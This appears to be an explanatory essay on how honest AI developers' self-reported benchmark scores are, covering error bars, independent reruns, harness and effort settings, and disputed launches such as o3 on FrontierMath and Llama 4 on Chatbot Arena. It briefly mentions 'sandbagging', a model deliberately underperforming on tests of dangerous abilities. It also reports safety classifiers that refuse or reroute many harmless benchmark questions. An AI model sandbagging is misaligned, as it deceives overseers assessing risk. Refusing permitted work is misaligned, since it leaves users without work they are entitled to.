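# The honesty of AI developers' self-reported benchmark scores, and what sustains it

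## What a benchmark score is and why AI developers publish their own

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August 2026, is typical, with one column for the new model, one for its predecessor and three for rivals' models. A self-reported score is one that a developer measures for its own model, as developers mostly do. An independent run is the same test carried out by a party that did not develop the model. Developers gain from high scores and control how their own tests are run, so readers have reason to ask how far to trust self-reported scores, and whether competition makes them less trustworthy over time.

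*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove cut as a reference point for measuring heights. Computer buyers later used benchmarks to choose between machines. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) dates AI benchmarks to the 1980s, when the US military research agency DARPA funded a standard test for speech-to-text systems. Because the test was easy to repeat, researchers could change a system, run the test again and keep the change if the score rose. The field still works this way, so a benchmark score has long been a target as well as a measurement.

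### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a simple example of a benchmark, with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reports on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page an accuracy of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.

Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-to-run tests, gives a sample question on its *GPQA* page. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. Because of the uncertainty principle, the energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is big enough.

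To put that question to a model, a tester needs a harness, the software around the model during a test. The harness puts the question in a prompt that specifies the answer format, sends it to the model, retries if the connection fails, and extracts the chosen letter from the reply, usually with a text-matching rule. On other benchmarks it may also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Each letter that matches the answer key earns one point, and the score is the total divided by 198. When Inspect Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in December 2025, the model scored 65.2%, which works out to 129 correct answers.

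Even here, testers run the test differently. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. The default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect on scores. One model averaged between 74% and 80% across the variants, a spread that chance could explain. The choice of harness matters much more on tests where the model works through a long task with tools.

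A benchmark score depends on the questions and on the settings, which are the model version, the harness, the prompt, the number of attempts, and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a question before answering). A model that gets several attempts, with credit for the best one, will outscore the same model with a single attempt. Google's *Model Evaluation* document for Gemini 3 Deep Think specifies one attempt per question unless otherwise stated, with scores on smaller benchmarks averaged over several trials.

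### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model gets 85% of the 198 questions right. (The best models have left that figure behind. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is now an archive, because scores have bunched up near the ceiling.) Another 198 questions of the same difficulty would have produced a slightly different score, and so might a second run on the same ones. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

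SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for the score of 85% it runs from about 80% to 90%.

Comparisons between models are even less certain, because both scores have an error. If two models each score about 85% in separate tests, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points, and the gap has to exceed roughly 7 points before chance is unlikely to explain it. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and the effect of that shared difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the threshold falls to about 5 points. This method requires each model's result on every question, but a launch table gives only total scores.

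Running the test several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions are on the test. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, four runs halve the variance of the score, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that formulas of this type estimate uncertainty poorly on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, which includes GPQA Diamond. The error is small at a score of 85%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 79% to 89%. The error grows as scores approach 100%.

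Developers seldom publish any of this. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which companies put the top result in bold without testing whether the lead is real. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, says that scores without error bars are still the norm. A two-point lead on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that one model is better than another. A small reproduction gap, meaning the self-reported score minus the score from an independent run, is not evidence of cheating. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap.

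### Who reads the scores

Developers have innocent reasons to test their own models. They run benchmarks throughout development as an easy way to check progress. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer gives them access, so the self-reported score may be the only one available on launch day.

Buyers are one of several audiences for a published score. The best evidence on how they use scores comes from 19 interviews that Hardy and colleagues held in September 2024 with people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development and policy. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score was not enough to settle the choice, and people in product and policy jobs generally wanted further tests closer to their own use. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A good score therefore probably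 helps a model get shortlisted, which is still worth having. Nineteen interviews, all in the United States, can't show how much that adds to sales.

The effect of scores on investors is less clear. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, describe scores as part of corporate marketing aimed at customers and investors. But a first place does not guarantee a higher share price. 黄 (2026), in *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* ("Google retakes first place in large models, but Wall Street isn't buying"), reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the top of Artificial Analysis' index on the day its parent company, Alphabet, published quarterly results. The shares fell by as much as 10% in after-hours trading, amid worry about capital spending. This is weak evidence against the claim that scores attract money, because there was a lot of other news that day and the ranking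 was independent. Prospective staff presumably look at the tables too, given how hard laboratories compete for researchers.

Journalists and competitors repeat the scores that developers publish. The Next Web (2026), covering the launch of GPT-6 Astra, repeated OpenAI's figure of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, up from 83.0% for an earlier model. In its Deep Think document, Google took rivals' scores from their own reports unless it noted otherwise, so one company's self-reported number can end up in another company's table.

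Regulation can give developers a reason to want low scores. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties, so a developer might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Eriksson and colleagues discuss deliberate underperformance on a test under the name "sandbagging". The scores in launch tables measure abilities that developers want to advertise, so developers are tempted to overstate them.

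Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, they argue that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish what their models can do. Speed must be part of the reason, since the big AI conferences take five or six months from submission to publication, while Gemini 4 Carbon appeared 15 days after Google had released its previous flagship to users. Peer review was never much of a guarantee that a number was right, but unlike a blog post, it put a reader with no stake in the product between the developer and the public. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that AI benchmarks, unlike school exams such as the SAT, also typically run without a proctor and reuse the same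 questions year after year.

### Accuracy, representativeness and completeness

A benchmark report can mislead readers by giving the wrong score. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

A published score can also be correct but come from unrepresentative settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) lists 88.1% for GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond, some 23 points above the 65.2% that Inspect Evals obtained. OpenAI used "high" reasoning effort, while the model's default for developers is "none". Inspect Evals does not state the effort level of its run, but the run took about two minutes, against 70 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the model did little or no reasoning. If so, both numbers are correct, and a customer who keeps the default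 gets something much closer to the lower one. OpenAI labels the table "high" and gives the default in the same post, but someone who sees only the 88.1% in a news story has no way to tell that the settings differ.

Test questions can also be unrepresentative because they or their answers were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model does produce the right answers, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions it has not seen.

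Finally, a developer can report selectively, publishing accurate scores obtained with sensible settings while withholding others. If a new model is exactly as good as its main rival on ten benchmarks, chance will put it ahead on about five, and a table of only those five will show it ahead on every one. Baack and colleagues think launch posts probably don't reflect everything a developer ran internally, and they describe the published benchmarks as a curated subset. A curated subset can still include bad results. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 post included three results on which the new model scored below GPT-5. For one of them, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 a helpful extra prompt, which it disclosed in a footnote.

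Honesty in self-reporting has three parts. Accuracy means that the published number is what the test yields when run as described. Representativeness means that the model, settings and questions resemble what users will encounter, or that the report plainly states how they differ. Completeness means that the developer also publishes unfavorable results. A score is inflated if it exceeds what the released model achieves on unseen questions under ordinary, stated settings, which happens when accuracy or representativeness fails. Selective reporting, a failure of completeness, need not inflate any single score, so rerunning the published tests will not expose it.

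All of these failures can happen without deliberate deception, in which a developer publishes a number to make readers draw a conclusion it knows is false. Many misleading numbers have more ordinary causes. Contamination can happen by accident when a developer collects training text from the open web. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with its infrastructure.

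Honest mistakes may still tend to favor the developer. Hardy and colleagues interviewed a research scientist whose team looked for an error when its scores fell. That is sensible, but if developers search for bugs after a surprisingly bad result and launch after a surprisingly good one, most of the errors that remain will make their models look better, even if nobody intended it. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, but they can check whether a score holds up, whether its settings are ordinary and whether other scores are missing. Accuracy, representativeness and completeness therefore describe a developer's published results here and imply nothing about its motives.

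### What "converging downward" means

The central question is whether competition makes self-reported scores less honest over time, and which arrangements for registering, running, paying for and policing tests would keep them honest. The worry about competition is that developers will drift towards the practice of their least honest competitor on accuracy, representativeness or completeness. For example, if one company starts to publish its best result out of many attempts, its rivals' single-attempt scores look poor by comparison, and the rivals switch too.

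This claim is narrower than "AI companies exaggerate". Establishing it requires measurements from at least two dates showing that the more careful developers have moved towards the less careful ones. One developer caught with a false number would not establish it, and neither would a steady level of inflation that all developers shared from the start. Rising scores are not evidence for it, since the models have improved. The claim could also hold for one part of honesty and fail for another. For example, published numbers might reproduce as well as ever while developers become more selective about which results they put in their tables.

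A change in the tests could also be mistaken for a change in honesty. Baack and colleagues found that launch posts in 2025 increasingly reported benchmarks in which models carry out long tasks with tools. The harness affects scores on these tests far more than on GPQA Diamond, so gaps between self-reported scores and independent runs could widen even if developers were as honest as before.

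## How to compare a reported score with an independent run

The most direct way to check a self-reported score is to run the benchmark again. The tester runs the released model with the developer's stated settings, then subtracts the result from the developer's score to get the reproduction gap. The tester then works out how much of the gap chance could explain. Inflation is only one possible explanation for the rest.

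A reported score and an independent run are comparable only if they test the same model. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, contrasts Anthropic's self-reported 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with a best result of roughly 59–61% in independent runs by the company Scale AI. But Scale AI had not yet tested Fable 5 or the other flagship models of June 2026, so the gap of about 20 points combines any inflation with the difference between newer and older models. A related problem arose in 2025, when the headline scores for OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 came from versions that differed from the released ones.

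### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers, among models released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark at the default temperature and averages the results. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

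| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
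| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch tested whether each model's published score differed from Epoch's own result by more than chance would explain, and none did. The largest gaps were one standard error, about half the gap needed for statistical significance. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had used majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

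This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With a standard error of 2.7 points, as for Qwen 3, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 5.3 points (1.96 × 2.7), or more than ten questions out of 198. If the developer had inflated the score by 3 points, the test would have had about a 20% chance of detecting it. Even if all seven developers that reported their own scores had added 3 points, the chance of finding no significant gaps would still be nearly one in five.

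Averaging the gaps makes the test more sensitive. Without Mistral, the mean gap is +1.1 points, and Epoch's errors give it this standard error:

SE(mean) = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points, so the developers could have reported their scores accurately or overstated them by 3 points on average.

### Why the shared questions matter

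Epoch's standard errors are not quite right for this purpose because they include the luck of which questions ended up on the test, as Miller's method does. Their size confirms this. When a model answers 198 questions 16 times, randomness in its answers can't produce a standard error above 0.9 points, but Epoch's are between 2.0 and 3.2.

The luck of the questions matters to someone who wants to know how good a model is at science in general. But the developer and Epoch used the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to suit a model, both scores go up, and the effect disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Provided the settings match, only the randomness in the answers remains:

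SE(gap) = √[(σ²/n) × (1/K₁ + 1/K₂)]

Here σ² is the variance of the model's score on a single question across repeated answers, averaged over the questions. The term n is the number of questions, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs by the developer and the independent tester.

For GPT-5, a single run with a score of 84.5% would have a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch's figure is 2.2 because averaging removed some of the randomness. If Epoch ran the model its usual 16 times, σ² must be roughly 0.04. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.5 points if OpenAI ran the test once, and a gap would have to exceed about 2.9 points to be significant. If OpenAI averaged 16 runs, the standard error is about 0.5 points and the threshold is about 1 point. Under Epoch's method, the threshold is 4.3 points. The actual gap was 1.2 points, so whether chance is a good explanation depends on how many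 runs OpenAI made, which Epoch's table does not record.

The gaps in the table also suggest that Epoch's error estimates are too large for this comparison. If the estimates were right, the seven gaps would typically lie 2 to 3 points from their mean, and a standard deviation as small as the observed 1.0 would occur about one time in a hundred. If we instead estimate the error from the spread of the gaps, their mean of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 0.4. The mean is then about three standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level even with seven models. On this reading, developers' scores were about a point higher than Epoch's.

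A possible error in one row of the table makes that conclusion less certain. Epoch lists 74.9% as the self-reported score for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives that number for the earlier Opus 4 without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, the newer model's GPQA score used extended thinking. Epoch may therefore have compared Opus 4's reported score with a run of Opus 4.1. Removing the row hardly changes the mean gap but leaves it just short of statistical significance.

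A one-point gap is only two questions, and a developer could gain that much by using a prompt it knows suits its model, without misreporting anything. The comparison makes it unlikely that leading developers were routinely adding 5 or 10 points to their GPQA scores. It can't rule out contamination, which raises the reported and independent scores alike.

It also can't rule out large gaps for other models, since it includes only one per developer. Epoch had found such a gap before. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature.

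The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends can be a several times more powerful test, according to work by Wang (2025) cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Epoch already publishes logs of every answer on GPQA Diamond and how the software marked it, behind a CAPTCHA that keeps out programs collecting text for training. If developers published similar logs, anyone could find the questions on which two runs differed and see whether the cause was a wrong answer, a lost connection or a formatting error.

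### How often anyone can make the comparison

Most published scores have no score from another party to compare them with. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited a database that by June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs.

That party was often not the developer. For example, only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5 came from OpenAI. The 98.2% therefore shows how rarely a self-report and an independent run exist for the same model and test, but it is not a count of unchecked self-reports. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the database had scores from both the developer and an outsider for only 12 of the 401 models it covered. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks with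 tools, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outside checks are therefore relatively scarce on agentic benchmarks, where the harness matters most.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, or 52%, the scores differed by more than a threshold of 5%. A reader could easily take this to mean that half of all self-reported scores fail to reproduce, but the method can't support that. It flags a group whenever

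(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05.

The result is the same whether the developer's score is the highest or the lowest, and Reuel and colleagues do not give the direction of the differences. Some of the disagreements don't involve the developer. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the database has a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different ones. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the highest came from Artificial Analysis, which is independent.

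The threshold also doesn't account for chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two testers each run the same model once on the same 198 questions, with difficulty spread evenly from trivial to impossible. By the formula above, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. On a 30-question mathematics contest, a difference of two questions is enough to exceed the threshold. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow as more organizations report. The choice of denominator matters too. Among all pairings of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had a difference above the threshold.

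In their audit, Reuel and colleagues also checked 180 pairings with scores from both a developer and a third party, to see whether the records included two basic settings needed for a rerun, the temperature and the maximum output length. On average, the developers' records included 0.0% of these settings and the third parties' records 16.6%. The zero may partly reflect how the database collects results, since developers do publish some settings, such as the maximum length of extended thinking in Anthropic's post on Opus 4.1. But 16.6% is also poor, and a tester who can't find the settings has to guess them.

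### Innocent reasons for a gap

On agentic benchmarks, the harness alone can produce a large gap. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to access the model can matter even more. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

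A dispute in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar games, involved a still larger gap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's setup kept it and summarized older material when space ran out. François Chollet, who co-founded the organization behind the test, accepted such general-purpose settings if they are open to every customer and the tester reports them along with the cost. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark itself. Neither score was false, and the 30-point gap alone does not show whether OpenAI was honest.

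Scores for models with downloadable weights can also depend on the host, because many companies host these models and some do it badly. Epoch ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts GLM-4.6's score at around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst. Some hosts rejected requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch marked a question wrong in this experiment if three retries failed. Others returned empty or truncated replies. Amazon's service never received the instruction about reasoning effort, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed equally well at the low, medium and high levels.

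Most of these faults lower the score. Dropped connections, truncated replies and strict formatting rules can lose points but almost never add any. In Epoch's runs, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because answers in the wrong format received no credit. A careless rerun therefore tends to come out below the developer's score, as a careful rerun would if that score were inflated. Before suspecting the developer, it makes sense to check the logs for errors and repeat the test through the developer's own interface. If the developer will share its harness, running the model in that is better still, because if the gap then disappears, the setup caused it.

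A bias in the opposite direction can make the gap between the two scores look smaller than it should. Epoch describes testers experimenting with hosts until they can replicate known scores. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but if the known score is the one being checked, testers will keep looking for problems while their result is too low and stop once it matches, so the run is no longer fully independent. Testers can avoid this by getting the setup to work on a different benchmark first.

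### When a model refuses the test

Sometimes an outsider can't run the whole test on the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. They also checked for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they would flag some harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

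Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than an average session, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, described the consequences for testers. Those using Anthropic's API got a refusal when a question was flagged, unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. They had to either count refusals as failures or publish a score that combined two models' answers.

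Artificial Analysis (2026) used the fallback and published the blended scores. It found that Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in its index and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with the fallback, including 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, that score dropped to 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. The difference of almost 38 points is the share of the test that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. Neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without its filters. Anthropic offered a version of the same underlying model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, but only to selected organizations.

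The organizers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. In Anthropic's own coding harness, the switch to Opus 4.8 could happen in the middle of a task. The harness recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It sends private questions to a developer's servers only if the developer agrees to retain nothing, and Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Private questions protect against contamination, so the retention rule prevented a type of test that is especially useful for checking a developer's claims. Anthropic also suspended access to the model for a time after the launch, and outsiders could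 not rerun any tests during that period.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this later version still refused frequently in September. It scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when fallback models helped with some tasks, and 79.03% when those tasks counted as failures. The refusal rate can also depend on the harness. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Two testers who both count refusals as failures could therefore get very different scores if they use different harnesses.

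## How to check the model and settings behind a score

Rerunning a benchmark takes money and access to the model. Readers who have neither can still learn a lot from a launch post, its footnotes and the accompanying technical report. They should ask six questions, in this order:

1. Is the tested model the one on sale? Words such as "preview", "experimental" and "internal" are warning signs, and so is a model name that differs from the one customers select.
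2. How much reasoning effort did the model use, and how many attempts did it get at each question?
3. Which harness ran the test, and did every model in the table use the same one?
4. Who wrote the prompt, and did they adjust it to raise the score?
5. Where did the rivals' scores come from?
6. Has the developer changed the number since publishing it?

The answers can move a score by tens of points, as three disputed launches show.

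### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model use a lot of computing power while it answers. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance does not explain it.

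Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or different questions. OpenAI used 180 problems dated November 2024, and Epoch used 290 dated February 2025. The difference in questions alone probably can't explain the gap. The released o3 solved 10% of Epoch's problems, or 29. If Epoch's set included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, and all 29 that o3 solved were among them, the model would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set, well short of 25%.

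According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, with less test-time compute available and extra training for chat and product use. ARC Prize had tested both on its own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which gives a second measurement of the difference. The preview scored 76% in a low-compute configuration and 88% in a high-compute one. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, and at high effort it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

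The preview's high-compute run used about 172 times as much compute as its low-compute run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the high-compute run took 1,024 samples per task, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task, while the low-compute run took 6. Compute explains only part of the later drop, because OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

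According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained that OpenAI had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general. Those are sensible changes to a product, but they mean that the 25% score came from a system nobody could buy.

Nobody has shown that the 25% was inaccurate. Chen mentioned the unusual settings when he announced it, and according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. But the comparison was unrepresentative, because Chen set an unreleased model at extreme settings against products people were already using, and a news story that repeated "25% against 2%" left out that qualification.

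A reader should also check which version of the benchmark a score comes from. Epoch AI raised its token budget for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, which lets a model work longer on each problem. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after such changes are not comparable, even under the same benchmark name.

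### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, which the company LMArena runs, users see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. LMArena bases its ratings on these votes, not on an answer key. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the Arena. LMArena then ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

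Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, attributed the 1417 rating to "an experimental chat version". In the same sentence, Meta advertised Maverick's performance-to-cost ratio, so it was presumably combining one model's performance with another's price. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also tightened its policy and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons.

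Meta denied having artificially boosted Llama 4's scores with an internal version (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, later contradicted the company. In an interview with the *Financial Times* as he left to found a startup, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

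LeCun was senior enough to know. But he also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction, so his account may be secondhand and is not neutral. The Arena episode doesn't depend on it, because Meta's own announcement and LMArena's statement establish that the ranked model was not the released one. LeCun adds the claim that the practice went beyond the Arena. If he is right, no single model could produce all the scores in Meta's launch table. (Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the launch, which is a problem of missing results.)

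Here the model's name was enough to detect the substitution. The Arena entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", while the model people could download was "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct".

### Effort and attempts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. A note under the scores in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Scores in different rows of the table may therefore come from different effort levels.

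Choosing the best of several results inflates a score slightly, even if the effort levels are equally good, because the highest result usually had some luck. For six equally good levels with one run each, statistical theory gives

expected highest score ≈ true score + 1.27 × SE,

where SE is the standard error from randomness in the answers. The GPT-5 figures in the previous section imply an SE of about 1.4 points for a single run of GPQA Diamond, so the best of six would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Averaging several runs at each level reduces this bias. So does a real difference between the levels, since fewer of them then compete for first place.

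Extra attempts can have a larger effect. If a model has probability pᵢ of solving task i on each attempt, the share of n tasks that it should solve within k attempts is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could rarely solve. OpenAI gave both sets of scores in the text and used the single-attempt scores for both models in its table. If it had compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score, Astra's lead would have grown from 32 points to 43.

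A maximum-effort score is a legitimate measure of what a model can do. Researchers who track progress want to know this, and people who assess dangerous abilities need to know it because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's score of 100% is useful evidence about risk, and OpenAI classified its cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", a risk threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. But the version that OpenAI launched refuses to write such attacks, so the score doesn't show how it would perform on similar work for customers.

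A buyer needs to know how well a model performs at an effort level they would pay for. A maximum-effort score can still help if that level is on sale, the developer states the cost and time next to the score, and rivals' models were tested the same way. The level used for the o3 preview's score was not on sale. Customers could buy GPT-5.1 at the high effort level used for its GPQA Diamond score, but that score was a poor guide for those who kept the default setting.

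### The harness, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute described in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 7.8% and 38.3% came from different games as well as different harnesses. The 7.8% is from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses unpublished games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the 38.3% was for the public games, on which Sol scored 13.3% in the standard harness. The harness therefore explains 25 of the 30.5 points between the two scores. OpenAI's setup also cut the model's output to about a sixth.

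ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the context features that each developer has designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
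| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

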